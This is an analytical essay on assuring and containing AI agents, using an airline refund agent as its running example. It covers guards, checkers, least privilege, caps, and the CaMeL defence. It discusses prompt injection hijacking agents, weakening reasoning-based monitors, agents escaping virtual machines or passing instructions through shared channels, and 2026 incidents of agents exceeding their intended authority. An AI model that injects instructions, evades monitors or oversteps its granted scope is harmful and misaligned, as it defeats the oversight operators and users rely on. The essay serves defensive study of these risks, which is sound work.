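Engineers present their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that supports one main claim with smaller claims and supports those with evidence. The airline might claim that wrong payments will cost it less than $35,000 a month. This follows if the agent's error rate is at most 2.3%, the average wrong payment is at most $150 and there are at most 10,000 requests a month. Evidence for the error rate could come from a review of past decisions. A critic can see that the argument would fail in a month when storms brought in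 more than 10,000 requests.

An assurance case can also make testing more informative. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another n. Bloomfield and Rushby cite statistical work showing that, if the engineers already have strong reasons to think the system has no faults, the same test can support a prediction of about 10n hours. Aircraft makers could therefore proceed in stages. A few new aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in their first year. Justifying that would take about 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's record would then help justify the next year's flying.

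This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini's argument that no feasible amount of testing can show extreme reliability. It probably doesn't help with language models, because the strong reasons have to come from understanding how the system works. A model learns its behaviour in training, and nobody can explain in enough detail why it will handle every request properly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to rely on AI components as little as possible and to seek assurance for the parts around them, though they accept that many systems will need some assurance of the AI too.

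### Checks that run while the system works

If engineers can't show in advance that a component will always behave well, they can check what it does as it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby call a part that does this a guard. The airline could add a guard that compares each refund with the ticket price and blocks any that is larger. Its engineers could prove that this guard works without understanding the agent.

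A drone flown by AI is a good candidate for this approach if it is safe whenever it stays within a defined area. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave the area, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

Self-driving cars are harder to guard. A guard can compare a planned manoeuvre with the positions of other road users, but those positions usually come from another AI component. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same information would probably have let the car continue.

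Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus with its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. Similarly, no simple guard can tell whether a photographed death certificate is genuine, but the airline's refund desk could accept only certificates that its software can look up in an official register.

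The clearest progress since 2024 has been in proving properties of conventional software. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, verifies Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real software on the same inputs to see whether they agree. This last step is only testing, so it could miss a difference that lets the real software violate a property proved for the model. For con-leche, the proof covers the checking program itself, which is fast enough for everyday use and can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

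AI seems to be making such proofs much less effort to produce. Work on verifying the lean4lean checker has taken years. On 30 July 2026, Breitner began the experiments that led to the con-leche checker, and Lean included the finished checker by mid-October (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Guards are conventional software too, so more organisations may soon be able to prove theirs correct. A comparable proof about the refund agent would first need a mathematical definition of a correct refund decision.

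### Requirements that nobody can specify

Some requirements are hard to define precisely. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), the programmer Niko Matsakis gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula captures "prominently", although a graphic designer could judge most cases at a glance.

An airline might allow refunds after the death of a close relative and define this as a parent, spouse, child or sibling. Its engineers could prove that the software applies the definition, but the software would then refuse a passenger after the death of the grandmother who had raised her. Managers checking that decision might immediately see that it was wrong, yet be unable to write a definition that covered every such case in advance.

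Other requirements can be specified, but doing so is tedious. Matsakis expects programmers to leave these to AI agents, but somebody still has to check that the agent's formal version matches what the programmer wanted. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the general problem of resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem. Particular ambiguities can still be easy to resolve, since the programmer can often just say what she meant.

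For requirements of both kinds, Matsakis proposes that the agent keep a record that a machine can partly check. When an agent judges that a program meets a requirement, it writes an evidence file listing its reasons and the material it used, such as functions and tests. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the listed material is accurate. If that material changes, the check fails until the agent reassesses the requirement. This guards against the mistake in Alglave and Cousot's passport example, where an agent relies on a conclusion about a form that the user has since edited.

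No program can check the reasons themselves, because they are in ordinary language. Other agents can reread them later, and Matsakis expects those agents to find things the original agent overlooked, particularly as models improve. Matsakis compares this to a ratchet that gradually makes the software more correct. The method is still an experiment, and Matsakis gives no figures for how many mistakes it catches. An agent could also leave out anything that counts against its conclusion, and the automatic check would still pass as long as the rest of the file was in order.

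Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests making the reasons easier to test by recording, with each decision, the condition under which the agent would have decided differently. If the refund agent records that it approved a claim because the passenger cancelled within 24 hours of booking, the airline can change the cancellation time to 25 hours, run the request again and see whether the agent refuses it. This shows whether the record predicts the agent's behaviour, which is what the airline needs to know, even if nobody can tell how the agent reached its decision. Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples from practice, not a controlled comparison.

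### Reviewers who cannot keep up

AI systems can now produce work much faster than people can read it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it.

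Even mechanical checking can overload a computer at this scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a 96-core machine. De Moura warns that the current method of running independent checkers won't work for the largest projects, some of which already exceed 50 million lines. Still, engineers can buy or build faster machines, whereas they can't speed up a human checker in the same way.

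If a refund check takes eight minutes, checking all 10,000 decisions would occupy about eight full-time clerks. If requests doubled and the airline hired nobody, the clerks would have to halve the time for each check and would presumably catch fewer errors. Under the cost rule, a $4 check on the lowest-confidence decisions, where 8% are wrong, costs more than it saves once clerks catch fewer than a third of the errors.

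Lumbroso points out that much human oversight of AI requires only approval, which a person who understands nothing about the work can give. Recording the reasons for each approval would help. In Virginia, judges used their discretion differently by race when sentencing people with identical risk scores. They didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became apparent only when researchers later analysed many sentences together.

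### AI systems as checkers

A second AI model can read decisions as fast as the first one makes them, but it may make the same mistakes, as even models from different companies often do. Claude and Lean's kernel don't have this problem, because the kernel is a conventional program that applies fixed rules and doesn't have to interpret a fare policy or theorem.

An AI checker can still be worth the money. If a second model costs five cents a request and misses half of the wrong payments, using it on every decision would cost $500 a month, and the errors it missed would cost another $15,000. The $15,500 total is slightly less than the airline would spend by having clerks check the least confident decisions, provided the second model doesn't block many valid claims.

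AI checkers that monitor agents often read the agent's visible reasoning as well as its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for checking.

Shared errors most undermine claims that a failure is extremely rare. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 requests and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same request only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning naive, because some situations are hard for every system and engineers can't feasibly confirm that failures are independent. By the rule of three, the airline would need 300 million trials without a joint failure to show directly that joint failures are this rare, which would take 2,500 years at its current volume. A second model can still save the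 airline money on refunds, but the airline can't rely on it to promise that one passenger's records will almost never reach another. For that, it needs a protection that still works when both models make the same mistake.

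## Containment: limiting what a failure can do

The simplest way to stop the refund agent from leaking other passengers' records is to give it no access to them. Then it can't leak them, even if it and any model checking it badly misread a request. This protection depends on the access restriction holding and on what the agent can still do within it.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. Even if the program can read nothing else, it can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, but then the customer has the wrong output as evidence and can ask for compensation. Or it may pass the data to its owner, usually without any sign that it has done so. The confinement problem is how to prevent this second harm. The refund agent's failures divide in much the same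 way, since a wrong payment appears in the accounts but a leaked medical certificate may leave no trace.

Lampson listed ways a program could leak a customer's data. The program could save the data in a file for the program's owner to read later, or send it in a message to another program. It could encode the data in the customer's bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also switch between heavy and light computing, so that another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

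Forbidding the program to call any other program would close these routes, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because the program needs the operating system for nearly everything it does. He proposed instead that anything a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted. Where the customer can't close a route, narrowing it may be enough. A bill in a fixed format, for example, can carry only a few bits or tens of bits of information.

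The customer confines the program from outside while it runs, so the customer doesn't need to understand the program or predict what it will do. This makes confinement attractive for AI agents, because nobody fully understands them. But Lampson promised only that a confined program can't leak, and confinement may stop it from working.

### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the powers its job requires. It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of the paper's examples is an airline where reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for people whose names they can supply, while boarding agents can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might deny reservation agents the list so that a police request for it goes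 to the right level of management. Even if the reservation agents are honest, they don't need the list to do their jobs.

| Principle | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | A short piece of payment code enforces the spending cap |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless a rule gives permission | Requests that nobody planned for go to a clerk |
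| Complete mediation | Check every access | The payment software checks the cap on every refund, including repeat attempts |
| Open design | Don't rely on keeping the design secret | The limits hold even if passengers know them |
| Separation of privilege | Require two parties for dangerous acts | A large refund needs both the agent and a clerk |
| Least privilege | Give only the powers the job needs | The agent can open one passenger's booking at a time |
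| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Conversations with different passengers share no memory |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | Clerks can deal with an urgent case without borrowing a password |

Simplicity is important because mistakes in a protection are hard to notice. Ordinary users don't try to get access in improper ways, so a system that allows it can work normally for years. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended inspecting protection software line by line. This is feasible for a spending cap but not for a language model.

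A protection's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work for the protection to hold. In Lampson's note, this includes the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs other programs and keeps them apart. For the airline's spending cap, it includes the payment software, the computer it runs on and any staff who can change the cap. The agent isn't part of it, because the cap holds whatever the agent does.

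Containment therefore still requires trust, but in parts that engineers can inspect and sometimes prove correct. The airline would lose this advantage if it only wrote "never pay out more than $75,000 a day" in the agent's instructions, because the language model would then be part of the trusted computing base and the cap would be only as reliable as the model.

### Zero trust

Companies have traditionally protected the edges of their networks, so anyone who got in could reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust aims to shrink such areas by moving the checkpoints closer to whatever needs protection.

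NIST defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request on a network assumed to be compromised. One component decides whether to allow a request, based on evidence such as the requester's identity, device state and recent behaviour. Another opens or closes the connection. Permission to use one resource doesn't give access to others, and the system can withdraw permission during a session.

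The name "zero trust" is slightly misleading, because everyone still has to trust the component that makes the access decisions, and Rose and colleagues list its subversion as a threat. Zero trust removes the trust a program gets merely from being on the company's network. Even if the refund agent runs on the airline's own servers and has opened a thousand bookings properly, the system still checks its right to open the next one. NIST's principles cover an organisation's own people and systems, so the airline can apply them to the agent and the clerks but not fully to the public.

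### Credentials, tools and approvals

The airline could apply least privilege by giving the agent its own account instead of a clerk's. It could then tell from the logs whether the agent or the clerk took an action, and it could shut the agent out without locking out the clerk. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) also recommends keeping long-lived credentials away from the language model. A separate program can hold them and, after checking a request, supply a short-lived credential that allows only a narrow range of actions. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second should never receive more authority than the first.

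Narrow tools can prevent some failures. Suppose the agent's payment tool accepts a booking reference but not an account number, and always sends the money to the card that bought the ticket. An attacker with complete control of the agent still couldn't choose where the money went, though a dishonest passenger might get an undeserved refund on a real ticket.

Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. But people who must approve everything stop exercising that judgment. *17,600 Actions*, by Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, recommends explicit approval for external and destructive actions and very little friction for routine, reversible ones. Even experts make mistakes. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction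 for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jetlagged.

The airline can also make some actions reversible. If it held every refund for a day, staff could cancel the bad ones they found in time, but every passenger would wait an extra day.

With a spending limit, no one has to judge individual transactions until the limit is reached. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, has a 24-hour limit and requires a second form of authentication for any transaction that would exceed it. The limit measures spending crudely because swaps between currencies count toward it. A user who swaps $10 into one currency and then into another has used $20 of the limit, even though most of the money is still in the wallet.

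### What a daily cap saves and costs

The refund agent handles about 333 requests a day and normally pays out about $50,000. Suppose the payment software allows up to $2,000 per refund. If the agent failed and paid every request the maximum, the day's loss would be about $667,000, minus what the passengers were owed. A limit of $500 per refund would reduce this to about $167,000, but an attacker could get around the limit by submitting more requests.

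A daily cap of $75,000 limits the day's loss to that amount, whether the cause is a misread fare rule, a bad update, a hidden instruction, an employee misusing the agent's account or something else. The airline doesn't need to know how likely any of these is. The cap has to cover all its agents together, because a shared fault could affect every copy at once, and ten agents with separate $75,000 caps could lose $750,000 in a day.

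The loss could also reach $750,000 if a single agent failed for ten days and nobody noticed. The system should therefore alert a manager when an agent reaches the cap, as well as stopping payments until midnight. Smaller faults might never reach the cap. For example, an agent that overpaid by $20,000 a day would stay under it and cost the airline $600,000 in a month.

On ordinary days, the cap would delay almost no refunds. If the standard deviation of individual refunds were about equal to their average and passengers claimed independently, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about $4,000 and would almost never reach $75,000. But storms make many passengers claim at once. Suppose a storm brings in 1,000 valid requests worth $150,000 in one day, and requests then return to normal. The airline can pay only 500 of them that day. Paying the other 500 uses up the next day's cap,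 which delays that day's 333 new claims, and another 167 claims wait the day after. In total, 1,000 refunds arrive a day late.

Other caps would give different results:

| Daily cap | Days after the storm to clear the backlog | Total delay (refunds × days waited) | Overpayment possible in a month without exceeding the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 9 | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| $75,000 | 3 | 1,000 | $750,000 |
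| $100,000 | 1 | 333 | $1,500,000 |

A lower cap catches smaller faults but makes passengers wait longer after a storm. The airline could instead have clerks check the 500 excess claims, which would cost $2,000 and take about 67 hours of work. A cheaper solution might be to raise the cap automatically when the airline's operations system lists more cancelled flights. The agent can't cancel flights, so a fault in the agent wouldn't raise the cap.

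Attackers can also exploit a cap. If 500 false claims for $150 each got through in a morning and used up the daily cap, the cap would limit the theft, but honest passengers would receive no refunds until the next day.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A spending cap limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, quotes a stricter principle, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger a consequential action. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a system called CaMeL that applies this principle by dividing the agent's work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

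1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never sees the contents of emails, documents or other untrusted sources.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material and extracts specific items from it, such as a date. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, carries out the plan and calls the tools. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
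4. Before each tool call, security rules use the labels to allow or block the action.

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder. A malicious email can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. The email might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email, so a rule can block the reminder or require the user's approval.

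At the refund desk, the passenger's own messages are untrusted too, so the request to the privileged model would have to come from the airline, for example "decide this claim under the bereavement rules". The plan might then use the quarantined model to read the date on a death certificate. An instruction hidden in the certificate could at worst make that model return a false date. That might win an undeserved refund, but it couldn't open another passenger's booking or redirect the money.

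The protection reduces the number of tasks completed. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks that one agent divides among four specialised agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output is available. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

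Other tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the benchmark AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but didn't stop every attack. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 7 of 21 workplace messaging tasks with its security rules on. A similar system completed 8, down from 15 without the rules. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a score of zero for CaMeL on another benchmark, AgentDyn.

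These figures come from different tasks, models and versions of CaMeL, so they don't give a single estimate of how much performance it loses. The loss seems greatest when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They had the privileged model prepare for many possible screens in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An agent at a refund desk follows much the same steps for every claim, so it would probably lose less performance under CaMeL than a personal assistant told to "do whatever Bob's email asks".

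Stronger models may also need CaMeL's protection less. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test without it, though they caution that in larger tests, attackers who adapt their methods have broken through every leading model tried. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. His argument is convincing if one successful attack could expose every passenger's records, but less so if another barrier limits each successful attack to one refund.

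CaMeL normally applies its rules as the plan runs, so it may not catch a problem until the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. The airline could require that every possible path through the plan include a clerk's approval before any refund above $500. If a path breaks this rule, the checker reports it and the privileged model can rewrite the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

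### Where containment breaks

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the boundaries their operators intended. Bhushan distinguishes agents that defeat a security control from agents that misuse access they already have. Bhushan calls the second case an authority failure, and it can happen even when every barrier works as designed.

CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. An airline would make the same mistake if it let its agent issue refunds without restricting each refund to the claimant's own booking. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has warned firms about agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Intended authority is difficult to enforce because people often don't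 state it. For example, a manager who allows an agent to "resolve complaints" probably doesn't intend it to offer everyone a free flight.

Barriers can also have bugs. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that security tests on a large number of general-purpose systems had found ways into all of them. They explained that it is hard to prove a system prevents every unauthorised use, because someone has to anticipate every possible threat. Capable agents make this worse because they may be good at finding flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorses a warning that an ordinary virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, can't contain a modern agent skilled in hacking. Barriers on separate systems help. If the agent escaped from its own machine, a cap enforced by the airline's bank would still limit what it could spend.

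An agent can also do harm through channels it is supposed to use. Air Canada's chatbot cost a passenger money by giving him a wrong answer. It didn't need the power to issue refunds to do this, so a cap on refunds wouldn't have helped him. The airline could narrow this channel, much as Lampson proposed for bills, by having the agent select from approved passages of the refund policy instead of writing its own answers. The agent could still select the wrong passage, and it would be less able to help passengers whose situation the policy didn't anticipate.

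The same trade-off applies to containment generally. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that an AI system from which no information could escape "is impossible, or at least pointless". Operators also loosen restrictions as agents become more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but each failure can do more damage because agents have more access.

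### Whether isolation can be enough

Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence each other if they share a channel (quoted in Willison, 2026). One agent leaves instructions there, and another reads them and changes its behaviour. Email and shared documents could be such a channel between agents that belong to different people.

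This extends Lampson's rule that anything a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. Isolation has to cover both agents and the routes between them, but agents that work together need some of those routes. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a group of them is safe, because one agent may pass on untrusted text that another treats as an instruction. Their extended version keeps instructions and data separate as they move between agents, but it reduced the completion rate for professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

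Isolation alone therefore seems not to be enough to contain agents that exchange messages with the outside world. Limits on their actions can still work. For example, a shared spending cap holds even if all the agents persuade one another to misbehave.

### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) raises a more general objection. It argues that nobody can contain an AI system far more intelligent than people, even in principle. The paper calls a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act.

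Their proof supposes that some procedure can determine whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T, one can build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T eventually stops, so the procedure could solve the halting problem by checking the new program. No procedure can solve that problem for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

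The proof is about sorting every possible program into harmful or harmless without a mistake. Bounded containment doesn't require this, because it can block some harmless actions too. The airline's cap stops all refunds, valid or not, once the total reaches $75,000, even if this delays honest claims after a storm.

The proof also assumes that the machine can perform at least one operation that harms people. Containment tries to remove such operations or limit what they can do. If the payment software can't send more than $75,000 a day, the airline doesn't need to predict whether the agent will try to send more. As in Lampson's account, the limit comes from outside the program and applies regardless of what the program computes.

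Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, but think such restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with problems like epidemics and climate change. They also note that completely isolating it would mean giving up its benefits. These are serious objections, but they concern the benefits lost through containment, not whether containment is possible.

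A cap works only for harm that somebody can identify and measure. An airline can decide how much money it is willing to lose in a day and set that limit in its payment software, but it has no comparable way to limit the harm from bad advice. Advice from a more intelligent system would probably be harder to check and more likely to be followed.

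## How organisations combine the approaches

An airline can cap the payments its AI refund agent makes, check the doubtful decisions and rely on the agent for the rest. Organisations that build AI into important systems often combine approaches like this, but they start from different ideas about what makes a system safe to depend on. Jan Bosch, Rick Kazman, Henry Muccini and Helena Holmström Olsson describe these ideas in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, which draws on 18 interviews with senior practitioners held in March and April 2026.

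The interviewees worked in fields such as defence, banking, aviation, energy and government, and they largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently and does nothing else. One, who works on defence surveillance, added that a small change to the input should produce only a small change in the output. They differed over how to achieve this with language models. Bosch and colleagues sort the interviewees' answers into four strategies, which they call operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based trust.

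### Four strategies

Operational trust depends on measuring results. One interviewee leads development at a company whose software schedules airline crews. Airlines have used such software for decades without being able to follow its reasoning, and thousands of crew members may wonder why they didn't get the trip they wanted. The company judges the software by how well its schedules work in practice, and the interviewee doesn't see generative AI as fundamentally different.

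This approach bases reliance on a track record, so it works less well when results are slow to appear. The interviewee found AI most valuable for recovering from disruptions, where results appear within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where they take weeks. The approach also works badly if a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the organisation discovers mistakes only after they happen.

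Engineering trust is closest to verification. Engineers divide a system into parts, test each one, and give the system more freedom only after it passes. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles described customers who wanted a vehicle to complete its mission and return after an operator pressed a button, which the consultant thought would require careful attention to about 250 separate parts. On one project, engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. During a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its fail-safe shut it down. The consultant blamed the skipped tests. The fail-safe and the controlled surroundings, both forms of containment, kept the mistake from being more expensive.

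The weakness of engineering trust is that methods for testing AI are still immature. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, and said the industry had no tools or methods to show that a system meets this target. By the rule of three, showing it through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. The architect instead plans to gather evidence over the next four or five software releases, although each release may make some earlier evidence outdated.

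Statistical trust means accepting a range of outputs instead of requiring exactly the right one. The defence surveillance company lets its language model vary the wording of an answer as long as the facts are correct, and it keeps the facts in a separate layer of conventional software. Its agents may also try a problem a hundred times before reaching a solution within an agreed margin of error. This still depends on a check that can recognise an acceptable solution.

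The company also has to watch for gradual changes in the system's behaviour. In an internal test, a prompt injection made the system "talk about puppies instead of ships", and the only remedy was a full reset that erased everything it had learned. Somebody also has to decide how much error is acceptable, and the company's customers struggle to do so.

Containment-based trust relies on protections placed around the model. A national government's digital platform, for example, masks citizens' personal data before the model sees it. Bosch and colleagues identify cost as the main weakness of this strategy. Each protection also covers only the harm it targets. Masking does not prevent faulty code, which matters here because about 94% of the platform's development staff use generative AI every day.

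### Matching authority to assurance

Many organisations use more than one of the four strategies, which Bosch and colleagues don't rank. Their main proposal, the alignment hypothesis, is that the authority an organisation gives to AI should fit what its checking methods, data quality, containment and human oversight can support. An organisation that gives AI more authority than these can support takes risks it can't manage, while one that gives it less maintains protection it doesn't need.

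The government platform is one of their examples of too much authority. Its agents help write requirements, code and tests, and analyse legal documents, while managers are still drafting the policies for using them. A retail bank, a partial example of the opposite, requires a human in the loop for every AI system and makes its customer-facing assistants answer from retrieved documents, although its AI mostly makes suggestions. The bank's interviewee acknowledged that these controls slow things down and described this as a deliberate trade for lower risk.

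How much checking is enough also depends on the strategy. The crew-planning company and the driver-assistance architect's organisation score broadly alike on the study's scales for checking and authority. That amount of checking may be enough for crew schedules, because airlines can see and correct a bad one, but it isn't enough for a car that may have less than a second to avoid a pedestrian.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it could easily become true by definition. If researchers decide that an organisation gave AI too much authority only after something has gone wrong, no evidence could count against it. To test the hypothesis, they would need to measure the fit first, then see whether badly matched organisations have more incidents or lower productivity. Bosch and colleagues leave this test to future work. Without it, nobody can tell whether the bank's caution is wasteful or prevents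 failures.

The researchers chose interviewees for variety and found many through their own professional networks. Most were senior technical staff, often at large companies, and few worked in law or compliance. The study therefore shows that the four strategies exist, but not how common they are or which works best. The researchers also relied on interviewees' own accounts of their organisations. They used language models to help summarise the interviews, but took quotations directly from the transcripts.

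The categories are interpretive, and Bosch and colleagues accept that another team might have divided the same interviews differently. They also accept that a few articulate interviewees may have had too much influence. Fairness and bias are missing from the model because they didn't come up as primary concerns. Customers and citizens might have raised them, but the study interviewed only people who build or manage the systems.

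A larger study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found a similar tendency to limit what agents do. It drew on 20 case studies and a survey of the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and more people could oversee the agents. The data come from April to November 2025, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The study also concentrated on systems that had reached users, so it can't show whether failed projects were less cautious.

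Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Agents in production differed from experimental ones less in ability than in whether the company could limit their access to information and check their outputs. This finding fits the alignment hypothesis, but it is not fully independent support because two of the three researchers also worked on the study that proposed the hypothesis.

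### Four questions for choosing a mixture

"Fit" is hard to apply without knowing what to measure. An organisation can get a more practical rule by asking four questions about each kind of action an AI system takes:

1. **How costly is a check?** If a check costs less than the loss it prevents, check every output. Otherwise, check the riskiest outputs and a random sample of the rest.
2. **How bad is the worst case?** If the organisation couldn't accept it, limit what the system can do so that it can't happen, even if the average loss is small.
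3. **Can someone reverse the action?** If so, checks can come afterwards. If not, the check or the limit has to come first.
4. **How soon does an error show?** If errors show quickly, a good record is a reason to rely on the system. If they show late or never, somebody has to look for them, because a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed.

Other frameworks use some of the same questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the severity of failure, the effort of checking and reversibility among the features that matter when people delegate a task to AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy AI should have in software security, and ranks reversibility as the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

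Being able to reverse an action is less useful if nobody notices the error in time, so organisations need to consider the third and fourth questions together. An airline that holds each refund for a day can cancel a bad one it finds that afternoon, but not one it first notices in the monthly accounts.

Ghanem also asks whether an attacker can influence the system's inputs and whether a person has time to review an action. An attacker can make a rare failure common, so where attacks are possible, the airline should focus more on the worst case than on the ordinary error rate. If there is no time for review, as when software blocks a suspicious connection, a person can set limits in advance and make each block expire automatically.

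When people have to approve every action, they soon stop paying attention, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". Ghanem argues that reviewing a sample of well-limited actions can catch more mistakes than asking people to approve every one. Approval also doesn't make an action reversible, since, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who authorised it.

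The four questions have very different answers for a refund agent, a medical advice chatbot and an AI-written proof:

| | Refund agent | Medical advice chatbot | AI-written formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $4, which is more than it saves on an average request | A clinician's time, while the patient waits | Minutes of computing, plus experts to vet the statement |
| Worst case | A large loss of money, or leaked passenger records | A patient's death | Other mathematicians build on a false theorem |
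| Reversible? | Payments often are, leaks aren't | Often not, once the patient has acted | Yes, the mathematician can withdraw it |
| When errors show | Wrong refusals early, wrong payments late | Late or never | When someone runs a checker |

### The refund agent

For refunds, the airline can rely on the agent in most cases, have clerks check the least confident decisions, and cap the daily total. It also needs to check a random sample of decisions, because passengers often complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but seldom when they receive one they weren't owed. If the airline corrected the agent using only complaints, the agent would gradually start approving too many refunds, and the resulting fall in complaints would look like an improvement.

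Passenger records need stricter treatment than payments, although the same agent handles both. A leak can't be undone and the airline may never discover it, so the airline should rely on access limits rather than later checks. Many companies are similarly cautious about agents that deal with the public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how organisations use agents, found that organisations give such agents narrow roles and strict limits, partly to protect their reputations.

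### The medical advice chatbot

A chatbot that gives medical advice has no equivalent of the spending cap, and its errors are hard to see. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 129 days of a free German service. The chatbot drew its answers from 221 selected documents and had instructions not to diagnose, recommend doses or change treatments. An automated reviewer rated 1,803 of the chatbot's 2,035 conversations good.

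Clinicians then reread 100 of the "good" conversations, chosen at random, and found clinically critical errors in four. At that rate, about 70 of the 1,803 would contain one, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 175. They also confirmed five critical errors among the conversations flagged for expert review. In one of the nine cases, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's emergency response didn't start. The automated review ran only after the 129 days had ended, and users were anonymous, so nobody could contact the person.

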